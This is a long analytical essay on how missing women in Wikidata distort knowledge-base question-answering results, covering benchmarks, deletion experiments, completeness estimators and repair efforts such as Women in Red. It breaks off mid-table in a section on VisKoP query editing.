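Suppose Donna Strickland's Wikidata item doesn't list her Nobel Prize. The item still links her to physics and to Gérard Mourou, her doctoral adviser and co-winner. A link-prediction program could use these facts to rank the prize highly among the awards she might have received.

A woman with no Wikidata item has no embedding, so a program that predicts missing facts cannot rank her for anything. When it predicts who else might have won a prize, for example, it can choose only from people already in the database. *OMNIA* (2026) points out that methods for filling gaps in knowledge graphs generally work with predefined entities and relations. At best, prediction can raise the coverage rate for a question to the share of people who have items. If 80% of the women in a profession have an item and a quarter of those items lack an occupation, perfect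 predictions would raise women's coverage from 60% to 80%.

Even a correct prediction may not be enough to answer a query. TransE scores facts with three parts, so it could predict that Strickland won the physics prize without supplying the year. A query for the winners in 2018 would still not return her. The program also ranks likely winners without setting a cutoff, so somebody has to decide how many to accept, and a count of winners depends on that decision.

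Language models are a partial exception, because they can name people who aren't in the knowledge base. If a model has learned about Strickland, it can answer "Who won in 2018?" correctly even though she has no item. A query that counts the winners will still return two, unless the system first creates an item for her and adds both the prize and the year.

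## What tests of question-answering systems have found

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether knowledge-base question answering (KBQA) is less accurate or less complete for women than for men. Some researchers have compared accuracy by gender, but in systems that answer from text. Others have deleted entities or facts from a knowledge base to see how the answers change, but they did not compare women and men.

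### Accuracy on questions about women and men

Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, examined four sets of questions that researchers used to test text-based systems. Natural Questions comes from Google searches, QB from an academic quiz game, SQuAD from Wikipedia articles and TriviaQA from popular trivia. Among the questions that involve people, far more involve men:

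| Question set | Involve a man | Involve a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.3% | 27.6% |
| TriviaQA | 83.3% | 20.3% |
| QB | 91.6% | 9.9% |
| SQuAD | 95.2% | 5.2% |

Some questions involve both, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

Gor and colleagues then measured the accuracy of a leading system of the time on each set. In three of the four, they found no significant link between accuracy and gender. The exception was Natural Questions, where the system did better on women:

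| Questions about | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 433 | 177 | 70.98% |
| Women | 161 | 35 | 82.14% |
| Both | 9 | 29 | 23.68% |

If accuracy were unrelated to gender, chance would almost never produce differences this large (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹²). Most of that result comes from the 38 questions about both women and men. Comparing only the first two rows gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the higher accuracy on questions about women is probably not due to chance either.

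A difference in accuracy between questions about men and questions about women may have little to do with gender. About 38% of the questions about people in Natural Questions concern film or television, and fewer than 5% concern science or technology, where the system struggled. To separate these influences, Gor and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a question changes the odds of a right answer while holding the others constant. The features included the person's profession, the wording of the question and how often the person appeared in the training data. With these features controlled for, the person's gender made no significant difference to the odds of a right answer.

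The mix of professions can also hide a disadvantage. In this made-up example, the system does worse on women in both fields:

| | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Share of men's questions | Share of women's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 92% | 88% | 35% | 80% |
| Science | 60% | 56% | 65% | 20% |
| Overall | 71% | 82% | | |

In each field, systems are four points less accurate on questions about women than on questions about men. Overall, they are more than ten points more accurate on questions about women, because most of those questions are about entertainment, where accuracy is higher. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Gor and colleagues warn that it could make systems look fairer than they are, and say they can't conclude much about women scientists from the Natural Questions dataset.

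The regression can also hide a gender gap. On Natural Questions, the odds of a right answer were about 40% higher if the person appeared more than twice in the training data. If a system does worse on some women because its training data rarely mention them, a regression that controls for those mentions will attribute the difference to the training data and show no effect of gender. This helps identify the cause of the gap, but the system still does worse on those women.

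The parts of QB and SQuAD that Gor and colleagues tested have only about 125 and 60 questions involving a woman, which is too few to reveal anything but a large difference. TriviaQA has about 930, so the lack of a significant difference there is stronger evidence. Gor and colleagues still describe their overall result as an absence of evidence for bias, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. All four systems relied on BERT, a language model from 2018, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how current systems perform.

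### Why these tests cannot detect missing people

To identify the person each question was about, Gor and colleagues used a Google program that matches names to known entities. They applied it first to the answer, then to the question, and finally to the title of the source document. They then took each person's gender from Wikidata, which recorded it for more than 99% of these people.

That high figure is a sign of the problem, because the comparison includes only people Wikidata already describes. If a woman has no entry for the program to match, the question about her drops out of the comparison or counts as a question about someone else named in it.

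The systems also answered from text, so a missing Wikidata item couldn't affect them. People wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at Wikipedia passages, so a woman whom Wikipedia doesn't mention can't be the answer to any of those questions.

One finding suggests that question-answering systems serve the same people poorly whether or not they use Wikidata. Accuracy was consistently low for people whose Wikidata items lacked one of the facts that Gor and colleagues looked up. On Natural Questions, the odds of a right answer were about a third as high when Wikidata listed no profession for the person. The system never consulted Wikidata, so the most likely explanation is that people with sparse items are also obscure in other sources.

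### Differences that cancel out in an average

A newer test shows another way an overall figure can mislead. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model questions with several right answers, along with documents retrieved for each. One set of questions, RoMQA, uses conditions from Wikidata, such as a person's occupation and place of birth. For each question, the researchers picked one man and one woman who both met the conditions. The model could choose either person, both, neither or "insufficient information", and the right choice was always "both".

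They measured bias by the mistakes. Their score is the share of replies that named only the man minus the share that named only the woman:

**group disparity = P(man only) − P(woman only)**

The system favoured men on questions about actors and filmmakers and women on questions about human rights. Across five of the nine topics, the gap averaged 1.75 percentage points when the researchers ignored its direction. The average fell to 0.04 points when they let gaps in opposite directions cancel, which would make the system look almost neutral.

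Retrieving documents about women didn't guarantee that the model would name them. On eight of the nine RoMQA topics, the system retrieved the woman's Wikipedia article more often than the man's, but its answers still favoured men on four topics. Park and colleagues then retrained the part of the system that chooses which documents the model reads, with a separate correction for each topic. This cut the average size of the gender gap by 51%.

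The gaps were small to begin with, and the model was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The test also shares a limitation with the older ones. Both people in every question come from a list of known correct answers, so the test can show when a system misses a woman who is in its data, but not when a woman is missing from the data.

### Who the test questions are about

Researchers tune their systems to do well on popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If few of the questions are about women, a system can do badly on those questions and still score well overall. In QB, for example, a system that got every question about men right and every question about women wrong would score about 90% on the questions about people.

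In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and analysed the questions in 20 of them. None of the papers gave better representation of social groups as a reason for creating the benchmark, and only three clearly discussed social bias in their data. None reported the gender of the people who wrote or labelled the questions.

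The benchmarks based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD, TriviaQA and DROP, had large gender gaps. Many of DROP's passages describe American football games. WinoGrande and HellaSwag came closest to balance. Both test everyday common sense, so their questions don't have to be about people who appear in an encyclopedia.

At least one common-sense benchmark, CommonsenseQA, mentions men more often than women. Kraft and colleagues could identify only 28 male and 5 female entities in it, so they also searched the questions for words such as "he" and "she". They found male words in 179 questions and female words in 49. A typical question asks what a man was practising while he worked on a sculpture. The answer doesn't depend on gender, and the man isn't a historical figure, so the writer could have chosen a woman.

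Some of the other counts are less reliable. For benchmarks without links to Wikipedia, Kraft and colleagues used a program to match names to Wikidata items. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it identified 480 names as real people. Characters in such problems are usually invented, so many of these matches are probably wrong. The errors have a limited effect on the gender ratio, because a first name usually matches someone of the expected gender.

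### Answer keys that repeat the omission

A more basic problem with KBQA tests is that their gold answers often come from the knowledge base that the system searches. VisKoP's count of Nobel laureates probably did, and the same can be true of every answer in a benchmark.

Cao, Shi and colleagues (2020) generated the questions in KQA Pro, the collection used to train VisKoP's language model, from a small knowledge base they built themselves. They matched the entities in an extract of Freebase, an older knowledge base, to Wikidata, then added 3,000 other entities with the same names to make the questions harder. The knowledge base has 16,960 entities.

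A program then filled in question templates with facts from this knowledge base. For each question, it produced a KoPL program, a SPARQL query and a gold answer, and kept only questions with a single answer. Paid workers rewrote the questions in natural English, and five others checked that each new version kept the original meaning. No step compared the gold answers with a source outside the knowledge base.

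One of the sample questions asks how many basketball players the Cleveland Cavaliers drafted. The query can count only players among the 16,960 entities, and this incomplete count is scored as the correct answer. A system that gave the real total from another source would be marked wrong.

Cao and colleagues asked experts to answer 200 of the questions by searching the same knowledge base, and the experts got 97.5% right. The best model got 90.55% on the full test. Both scores measure how well people and programs can find what is in the knowledge base, so neither would fall if it left out every woman who belonged in it.

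Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked the answers in a more recent benchmark more carefully, but against the same kind of source. For *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, they had a language model explore part of Wikidata, then write a question, an answer and a SPARQL query. They ran the query on Wikidata and kept the question only if the result matched the model's answer. If it didn't, another model could revise the query up to three times before they discarded the question. They kept 10,787 of 15,451 questions.

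Suppose this process produced a question about who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Donna Strickland had no Wikidata item. If the model used only the data, it would name two men, the query would return the same names, and this wrong answer would become the gold answer. If the model added Strickland from its training, no query that relied on the data could return her name, so the question would probably be dropped from the benchmark. In either case, the finished benchmark couldn't reveal that she was missing from Wikidata.

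Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in Wikidata can limit the quality of their questions. They checked 300 questions by hand and judged 96.3% correct, so serious errors seem uncommon. But they started from topics that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, and the people among those topics are less likely than most to have incomplete entries.

They also checked samples from 16 older benchmarks and found that, on average, only 57% of the questions had correct answers. In KQA Pro, 40 of the 60 questions checked did. Many of the faults, such as ambiguous wording or a year given as the answer to a question about a place, did not involve missing people. In other cases, the answer key left out correct answers. For example, the key listed only Lindsay Lohan for a question that asked for an American actress known for a film in which she starred.

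Starting with questions from outside the knowledge base avoids the problem. *Answering Complex Questions by Joining Multi-Document Evidence with Quasi Knowledge Graphs* (2019) describes 150 questions that students wrote about topics trending on Google. One asks which television actress was engaged to John Stamos and had appeared in *The Vampire Diaries* (Caitlin McHugh). In January 2019, Wikidata had no item for the answers to 29% of the questions, and for half of the 150 it had no fact connecting the question to its answer.

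Those figures would be lower for ordinary questions, because the students chose new and emerging topics. The figures also aren't broken down by gender. But unlike a benchmark generated from Wikidata, this approach can reveal when a woman is missing from Wikidata.

Companies could look for missing people in their own records of failed questions. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025) sorts such failures into categories by cause, including "Missing Entity in KG". Its example is a search for "princess noor horse", which may have failed because the horse or one of its names wasn't in the database. Comparing the numbers of women and men in this category would be an easy first check. It would mostly find people whom users had asked about by name, because a list of winners that omits one person doesn't look like a failure.

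### What happens when researchers delete entities

Since it is hard to know who is missing from a real knowledge base, some researchers create gaps on purpose. For the adapted questions described earlier, Patidar and colleagues deleted entities, facts, relations and whole types of entity from Freebase until a third of the questions had become unanswerable. They were more likely to delete obscure items than popular ones, because obscure items are more likely to be missing in practice.

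Some questions named entities that had been deleted, and a good system should report that it can't answer these. The three systems tested scored 27, 52 and 81 out of 100 on this when trained only on answerable questions. When they failed, they usually returned something anyway. When they were also trained on unanswerable questions, their scores across all types of deletion rose to between 83 and 87.

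These tests directly measure how a missing entity affects an answer, but their scoring hides the omissions that matter most here. When a deletion removed one of several answers to a question, Patidar and colleagues also removed it from the gold answers. A system that named two of three prize winners would therefore get full marks if the third had been deleted from the knowledge base. The researchers also used a more lenient score that accepts answers from the original knowledge base, but it only gives credit for finding the missing answer and doesn't penalise a system for leaving it out.

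### An error with nobody missing

Some wrong answers about women are not caused by gaps in the data. Correct the Internet, a campaign against search results that overlook sportswomen, publicized one example. When people asked who had scored the most goals in international football, search engines gave Cristiano Ronaldo as the answer, although Canada's Christine Sinclair had scored more, with 190.

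Sinclair was one of the best-documented players in the world, so the search engines almost certainly had information about her. They treated a question that didn't mention gender as a question about men. A KBQA system would make the equivalent mistake if it added a filter for male players to its query. It would rank the remaining players correctly but return the wrong person, no matter how many women the database contained.

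Some users who ask this question want the men's record, so the most helpful answer would give both the men's and women's records. A test can detect the mistake only if it includes questions that don't mention gender and have a woman as the right answer. The people who write the answer key also have to avoid assuming that these questions are about men.

### The sources behind AI answers

Chatbots that search the web can give a correct answer but support it with poor references. A study presented at Wikimania, whose results on deletion discussions appeared earlier, also examined the references that Google Gemini and Perplexity Sonar gave for the same group of people. The researchers judged the references using Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources, where editors rate each source's reliability.

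The AI systems' references were less reliable overall than Wikipedia's, and they were less reliable for women than for men. Wikipedia's references were more reliable in the women's biographies, so the AI systems can't simply have copied them for everyone. The systems may have relied more on other websites when answering about women, perhaps because deleted or disputed articles were harder to find, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

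This study is more relevant to missing entities than most tests because editors had proposed deleting the biography of every person in it. These people are therefore closer to the borderline of inclusion than Nobel laureates or film stars. However, the researchers measured the quality of the references, not the accuracy of the answers, and an answer with a weak reference can still be correct.

### How to test the effect directly

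A direct test would remove known women and men from a knowledge base and see how the answers change. Researchers would need complete membership lists from outside Wikidata, such as lists of prize winners or members of a parliament. They would first fill any gaps in the knowledge base, then use the outside lists as an answer key that stays the same throughout, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

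Those experiments removed links between entities but kept the entities. To simulate a missing entity, researchers would have to delete a person's item and every statement that points to it. If Strickland's name remained in Gérard Mourou's list of doctoral students, for example, a system could still find her. Researchers would also have to rebuild any search index or embeddings from the reduced data.

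Patidar and colleagues favoured deleting obscure entities, which is realistic. But if the women in a category are less famous than the men, this would delete a larger share of the women and make the effects of fame and gender hard to separate. A better method would be to match each woman with a man who has the same profession, a similar age and a similar amount of information in Wikidata, then delete women and men at chosen rates.

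Four versions of the knowledge base would be enough for a first test. The last column shows what a system that only runs queries should report if women are really 30% of the category:

| Version | Women removed | Men removed | Women's share in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Equal removal | 40% | 40% | 30.0% |
| More women removed | 40% | 20% | 24.3% |
| More men removed | 20% | 40% | 36.4% |

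The complete version shows whether answers are biased even when nobody is missing, so a mistake like the one about Sinclair would appear there. Arithmetic already predicts how removing people will change a simple share, so the other three versions are more useful for questions about records and firsts and for yes-or-no questions, where the effect depends on who is missing.

They are also useful for testing systems that can fill gaps from a language model's memory. Suppose such a system runs on the version with equal removal and restores half of the missing men but only a tenth of the missing women. Its answers would include 80% of the men and 64% of the women, and it would report women's share as 25.5%. The bias would come from how the system filled the gaps, because the researchers had removed both groups at the same rate.

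The researchers should also ask the language model the same questions without giving it any data, to measure what the knowledge base contributes. *Explore-over-Graph* includes this comparison. It also tests the removal of facts at four rates, from 20% to 80%. Repeating the gender test at several rates would show whether answers get worse steadily or suddenly fail once too many people are missing.

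The researchers would need to score each question on the complete version and on each reduced one. The drop in score measures the damage, and they could compare the average drop for women and men within each profession. Reporting the professions separately would prevent the cancellation that Park and colleagues found.

The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose a system restores 30% of the missing men and 20% of the missing women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to remove about 290 people of each gender. Fewer women than that have won a Nobel Prize, so researchers would have to use larger categories, such as members of parliament.

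## Adding missing women to the data

Yao and colleagues wrote that adding more women to Wikidata could solve the gender imbalance in VisKoP's data. But Wikidata already included far more women than VisKoP did. Zhang and Terveen's copy of Wikidata from October 2019 had about 1.2 million women, while VisKoP, whose data probably date from 2021, had 339,531. VisKoP's builders could have added more than 800,000 women by relaxing their filter, without anybody editing Wikidata.

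The filter also removed men, so relaxing it would have raised women's share only from 18.9% to about 22%. A higher share of women doesn't always mean more accurate answers, either. Take the earlier example of a category with 300 women and 700 men, where the knowledge base contains 180 of the women and 560 of the men:

| People added | Women | Men | Total | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 180 | 560 | 740 | 24.3% |
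| 60 women | 240 | 560 | 800 | 30.0% |
| All 120 missing women | 300 | 560 | 860 | 34.9% |
| Everybody missing | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30.0% |

Adding 60 women corrects women's share but leaves the total 200 people short. Adding all the missing women completes every list of women, but the program then overstates their share by almost five percentage points because 140 men are still missing. Adding women therefore corrects the answers to some questions but not others, and correcting them all requires adding all the missing women and men.

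### Four repairs

| Repair | Wrong answer it can fix |
|---|---|
| Create an item | A list, count or record omits a woman who isn't in Wikidata |
| Complete an item's statements | A query passes over a woman because her item lacks her occupation, her prize or its year |
| Query a wider subset | A system can't find a woman who is in Wikidata |
| Rebalance training data | A program guesses a woman's occupation wrongly because most of its examples were men |

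Of these steps, only creating an item adds a person to Wikidata. The next two are often needed as well, because a new item may still lack the statement that a query needs or fall outside the subset that a system uses.

Widening the subset is probably the easiest repair, because a system's builders can do it alone. In *WikiBias*, Stranisci, Lai and colleagues found 273,130 writers in a copy of Wikidata, but only 105,951 of them had an English Wikipedia page. A system that requires such a page would lose 61% of the writers. However, a larger subset contains more people with the same name, so the system will probably pick the wrong one more often.

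Rebalancing affects only what a trained model predicts. Radstok and colleagues tried it by adding real women and overcorrected, and Ripoll and colleagues point to another method, by Bourli and Pitoura, for reducing gender bias in Wikidata embeddings. Neither approach changes the result of a query that counts recorded facts. VisKoP uses a trained model to translate questions into queries, so a better balance of training questions might stop a model like that from translating "footballer" as "male footballer", but it wouldn't add footballers who are missing from the data.

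### Finding women who have no article

On Wikipedia, a link to an article that doesn't exist appears in red. Women in Red, which Roger Bamkin and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight founded in July 2015, takes its name from these links. Its volunteers have compiled about 150 lists of missing articles. An editor picks a name from a list, looks for independent sources and writes the article if there are enough.

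If a woman has no Wikidata item, a new article about her gives editors a reason to create one. If she already has an item, the article doesn't add anyone to Wikidata, but a question answering system with VisKoP's filter can include her the next time its builders copy the data.

Women's share of English Wikipedia biographies rose from about 15% when Women in Red started to 20.38% in June 2026. It is hard to say how much of that rise the group caused. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* found that women's share of new articles grew steadily from 6.98% in 2001 to 23.24% in 2022. Because this trend began long before the group did, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole rise to the group.

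The group created about 175,000 articles in its first five years, more than half the number of women's biographies on the English Wikipedia in January 2021 (about 333,000). However, the group also covers women's works and women's issues, so not all of its articles are biographies, and other editors would have written some of the articles eventually. In the biology study, editors affiliated with the group wrote nearly half of the newer women's biographies, so the group probably had a large effect, at least on the coverage of biologists. But even there, nobody knows how many of those articles would exist without the group. To find out, researchers could choose half the names on a list at random, ask volunteers to work only on those, and compare the two halves a year later.

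Art+Feminism instead organises edit-a-thons, events where experienced editors help newcomers write and improve articles. Kronk cites it and Women in Red as proof that organised campaigns can measurably narrow gaps, but gives no figures for Art+Feminism's effect. The number of articles written at an event would be a poor measure of this, because other editors may later delete some of them.

Wikidata has its own volunteer projects, including one that adds notable women. But Ripoll and colleagues point out that its editors usually don't know how other people use their work. An editor who has never seen a question-answering system miscount chemists has no particular reason to add the missing chemist.

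### Importing lists of people

Editors can also add people in bulk from a biographical dictionary or a professional register. They match each entry to an existing item where they can, and a program creates items for the rest. A good register is much better than a list of missing women because it covers everybody in the profession. Importing all of it raises the coverage rate for both women and men, as in the last row of the first table.

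The effect on women's share of Wikidata depends on the source. The Japanese Canadian Artists Directory added more women than men, but the *Biographical Directory of the United States Congress* is almost entirely about men. If some members of Congress were missing from Wikidata, importing them would make answers about Congress more accurate but lower women's share overall. Less conventional sources can help other groups too. Earlier research that Stranisci and colleagues cite found that combining Wikidata with records from communities of readers reduced the underrepresentation of non-Western writers.

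Bulk imports can create items with too little information. A register might give only a name, a profession and a licence number, which is enough to count chemists but not to identify the youngest or calculate the share who are women. Imports can also create duplicates. If a chemist has an item under her birth name and the register lists her under her married name, a careless import will count her twice. These problems do not justify leaving women out, but they are reasons to import dates of birth and other identifying details along with names.

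A more basic objection is that a woman may not appear in any register, newspaper or book. Kronk says that future research needs to examine both omission by editors and a lack of sources as causes of the gaps. Volunteers can fix editors' omissions fairly quickly, but if there are no sources, somebody has to publish one first.

### The Mappa Mundi project

Mappa Mundi, a project at the University of Cambridge, would publish some of that missing material in an interactive digital atlas of knowledge that mainstream sources have left out or removed. The broadcaster Sandi Toksvig called Wikipedia "patronising and deeply biased" in October 2026 while raising money for the project, according to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia's gender gap* (2026).

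The Mappa Mundi Project is still at an early stage. The University of Cambridge's *The Mappa Mundi Project at Cambridge* describes plans for pilot studies in the UK and Afghanistan, in which researchers would document women's experiences and expertise and build a first version of its atlas. Donations would pay for the research team.

McRedmond (2026), in *Wikipedia is a very odd target for the culture wars*, objected that anyone who wants to tackle misogyny online has better places to start. McRedmond could not name anybody who would benefit from a crusade against Wikipedia, except perhaps Toksvig. The blogger guestposter (2026), who quotes this passage at length in *Wiki*, wouldn't have chosen Wikipedia as a target either, but replied that many neglected histories of women deserve far more attention.

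McRedmond is right that criticising Wikipedia doesn't add women to it. Publishing new material about women could benefit people who ask questions about them, but only if the material reaches the databases used to answer those questions. Stephenson (2023) described Mappa Mundi as under development with Wikipedia and the WOW festivals, but the university's fundraising page mentions neither Wikipedia nor Wikidata as a partner. If the atlas stays separate, a system that queries Wikidata will give the same answers as before. If its creators publish records that editors can cite or import, the atlas could help with the women whom Women in Red can't write about for lack of sources.

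### Estimating how many people are missing

Volunteers want to know which categories have the largest gaps, but most categories have no complete list to compare with. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count wild animals. They catch some, tag them, release them and see how many of the next catch already have tags. If most do, probably few animals remain uncaught.

Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, applied this idea to Wikidata. They divided its editing history into months and treated an item as "caught" in a month if at least one edit involved it. One of their most accurate methods, the jackknife, estimates the true size of a category as:

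**N = D + ((k − 1) / k) × f₁**

Here *D* is the number of different items caught, *k* is the number of months and *f₁* is the number of items caught in only one month. Suppose that edits over ten months involve 90 women chemists, 20 of whom appear in only one month. The estimated total is 90 + 0.9 × 20, or 108, so about 18 women would be missing and the category would be about 83% complete.

The formula's estimate of how many items are missing depends on *f₁*, the number of items caught only once. If many chemists have appeared in only one month, it is reasonable to guess that editors haven't noticed some others at all. If every chemist has appeared in several months, *f₁* is zero and the estimate is that none are missing.

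Luggen and colleagues tested their methods on eight categories whose true size they could look up. The estimates settled close to the true number for municipalities in the Czech Republic, of which Wikidata had 6,256 out of 6,258. Wikidata had fewer than half of the roughly one million mountains, and the estimates correctly suggested that many were missing but were still far too low. Large batches of new items could also push the estimates too high, because many of those items had been observed only once. Importing a full professional register could therefore make Wikidata's coverage of that profession look less complete for a time.

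None of the eight categories consisted of people. The sizes of such categories are harder to estimate because the formula assumes that a category has a fixed size, but professions keep gaining members. Luggen and colleagues also suggest that a different kind of model might suit humans and musicians, because editors concentrate heavily on the popular ones.

### Estimates for women and men

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Gender Completeness in Wikipedia*, used the jackknife on the English Wikipedia. They collected five years of edits to articles about 121,535 people, guessed each person's gender from their name and estimated how complete each category was for women and for men. These are some of the results:

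| Category | Articles on women | Completeness, women | Completeness, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 25 | 78.1% | 90.1% |
| Police officers | 22 | 84.6% | 93.5% |
| Astronauts | 76 | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Politicians | 1,513 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Writers | 2,661 | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Scientists | 1,690 | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Nobles | 1,470 | 94.6% | 91.5% |

Men's coverage was more complete in 16 of the 29 categories and women's in 13, which is about what coin tosses would produce. Patel and colleagues highlight engineers, where women's coverage is 12 points lower than men's. But the estimate of 32 women engineers implies that only about seven of the 25 articles had edits in exactly one week. If three of those seven had received one more edit in another week, estimated coverage would have been 86% instead of 78%. A second estimator they tried put coverage of women engineers at 100%.

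The results were different in the nine larger categories, those with more than 1,000 articles on women. Coverage of women was more complete in six of them, and men led by at most a quarter of a point in the other three.

Even these results may not mean much, because the study seems to have missed most of Wikipedia's biographies. The English edition had about two million at the time, some 16 times as many as the study covered. Patel and colleagues took their lists from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* notes that DBpedia returns no more than 10,000 rows for a query, and the study's seven largest categories each contained between 9,500 and 10,000 people. Patel and colleagues therefore probably collected only the first part of each long list.

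The estimator nonetheless rated those seven categories about 95% complete or better. It couldn't detect the rest because it used only edits to the articles on the lists. It also can't "catch" a woman who has no article, because nobody can edit an article that doesn't exist. Any estimate that includes her is a guess based on how often people edit articles about others. Estimates like these might help volunteers choose where to look, but an outside list is much better evidence of how many women are missing.

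### Should editors stop adding men?

Patel and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's editors could respond to such estimates by temporarily adding articles about female engineers but not male ones. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* proposes the same for astronauts. It also raises the possibility that editors who favour deletion could remove articles about whichever gender is overrepresented in a category.

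Proposals to stop adding men to Wikidata, or to delete those already in it, would make the data more balanced but the answers less accurate. Patel and colleagues counted 554 male astronauts and 76 female ones, and most of that difference reflects whom space agencies chose to send. If editors refused to add the next man to fly, a program that used the data would miscount astronauts, and if he set a record, it would name someone else as the record holder. Deleting men already in the data would deliberately create more missing entities.

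Parity is also a long way off. On the June 2026 figures, the English Wikipedia would need almost 1.3 million more biographies of women to match the number about everybody else. Going by Women in Red's yearly figures, editors added roughly 19,000 in 2025. At that rate, reaching parity would take nearly 70 years, even if nobody wrote another article about a man.

Volunteers have limited time, and an editor who adds a missing woman chemist instead of a missing man doesn't make any answer worse. If Wikidata covers a smaller proportion of the women in a profession than of the men, adding women first also corrects the reported share of women sooner. In a profession where men are missing more often, the same policy would push that share further from the truth, although lists and records would still improve with each woman added.

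### Extracting facts from biographies

Once a woman has an item, a program can try to fill in its missing statements from text about her. Stranisci and colleagues built one that searches English Wikipedia biographies of writers for sentences that mention both an event and another person, then links that person to the writer. For example, it linked a writer to her son based on a sentence about her living in Beirut with her family. Both people must already have items, so the program does not add missing people.

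The extraction raised the number of events linking these writers to other people from 62,936 in Wikidata to 2,552,225. Stranisci and colleagues compared four groups of writers, divided by gender and by whether they were Western. They mostly counted writers as non-Western if they were born in a former colony with lower living standards or a weaker passport, or belonged to an ethnic minority in a Western country.

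| Group | Share of events, before / after | Events per writer, before / after | Writers with at least one event, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 65.1% / 67.7% | 2.3 / 33.1 | 27% / 81% |
| Western women | 25.6% / 20.5% | 2.1 / 23.8 | 30% / 83% |
| Non-Western men | 6.3% / 8.2% | 2.1 / 25.0 | 17% / 73% |
| Non-Western women | 2.7% / 3.0% | 1.9 / 22.0 | 19% / 74% |

Both non-Western groups gained a larger share of the events, while Western women's share fell by about five percentage points. Stranisci and colleagues describe Western women as losing representation. This is true of their share but could mislead, because the number of events about them grew about 32-fold, while the numbers for the other groups grew even faster.

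How much this matters depends on the question. A query that follows a single link needs only that link to exist, and Western women were the group most likely to have at least one link, both before and after the additions. If a query ranks writers by how many people they are connected to, its results would shift towards men, because the average man gained more connections.

The events also differed in content. The most common event was "married" for Western women, "published" for non-Western women, and "wrote" for both groups of men. Of the ten events that most distinguished women from men, seven were about marriage or parenthood. Stranisci and colleagues call this representational bias, meaning that the data associate a group with a stereotype.

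That association existed before the extraction. All five of the most common links for Western women were then about private life, such as spouse, child and sibling, because few of the Wikidata properties in the study describe professional relationships. Afterwards, "wrote" and "published" were among the top five. "Married" made up 1.7% of women's events, about twice the 0.8% for men but still a small share. A true statement about a marriage is more likely to do harm in a system that guesses missing facts from patterns in the data. It won't make a query about prizes return the wrong person.

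Errors are a more immediate problem for queries. Human checkers judged 84.5% of a sample of the extracted facts correct. If the rest of the data are similar, about 400,000 of the events are wrong. In one case, the program mistook a journalist's pen name for a different person. Adding the extracted facts to Wikidata without review would fill some gaps with mistakes that users could not easily distinguish from correct facts.

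### Recording the gender of living people

Gender statements matter most for counting women, and completing the missing ones would make answers about women's share more reliable. They are also among the most sensitive statements. A program could guess gender from names, as Patel and colleagues did for their study. But their program couldn't classify about half of the YouTubers and about half of the monarchs, and it had no category for non-binary people.

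*Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* chose not to use the same program, though it was available, because its dashboard was meant to include people who are neither male nor female. It instead removed 47,838 entries without a recorded gender. Leaving entries out of a chart is safer than adding guesses to a public database, where a wrong value would be attached to a named person and other systems would copy it.

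An editor who would have to guess a woman's gender can add her to Wikidata without stating it. She will then be missing only from answers that select people by gender. For a living person who has never made her gender public, that loss is small compared with the risk of publishing something she wanted to keep private.

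## Warning users and letting them correct answers

Filling the gaps in Wikidata will take years, and until then question-answering systems will rely on incomplete data. Their builders can help users catch wrong answers, and can avoid wording answers more strongly than the data support.

### Repairing a query in VisKoP

A VisKoP user types a question and clicks "Parse". The system's language model turns the question into a KoPL program, and the website draws the program as a tree, with a box for each operator and lines between them. Clicking "Run" gives the answer. For "How many countries share borders with both Germany and France?", the model produced two branches:

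```
Find(France)  > Relate(shares border with)      > FilterConcept(country) \

Or > Count
Find(Germany) > Relate(statement is subject of) > FilterConcept(country) /
```

This program returned 17. The right answer is three: Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

A user who opens the intermediate result of the Or box sees 17 countries, far too many to border both. The user can delete Or, choose And from a menu and connect it to the two branches. The Germany branch also needs the relation "shares border with", which the website suggests as the user types. After these two changes, the And box lists the countries that the program counted.

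VisKoP also warns users about programs that cannot run. For example, Count produces a number, so its output can't go into an operator that filters a set of items. These warnings don't cover programs that run but answer a different question from the one the user asked.

Yao and colleagues asked six volunteers to answer 20 questions that VisKoP could not answer correctly without help. The volunteers got 65.8% right. They took an average of 110.7 seconds per question, but the median was only 68.0 seconds because some questions took much longer than most.

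Accuracy without correction was zero by design, so the 65.8% doesn't show how often VisKoP is right in general. The volunteers were engineering graduate students who had received written and spoken instructions, and other people may find the tree harder to edit. None of the questions tested for gender bias, and many had well-known answers, such as the number of US states or the name of the president after Barack Obama. Somebody who already knows the answer can keep editing the tree until that answer appears.

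### What editing a query cannot fix

Editing helps when the system misinterprets the question, but not when a woman is missing from the data, because she is missing from every intermediate result too.

The table compares how three knowledge bases handle the query for the number of people who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics. One is complete through 2025, and the other two differ from it only in their data about Donna Strickland.

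| Step | Complete data | Strickland has no item | Her prize has no year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the prize | 1 prize | 1 prize | 1 prize |
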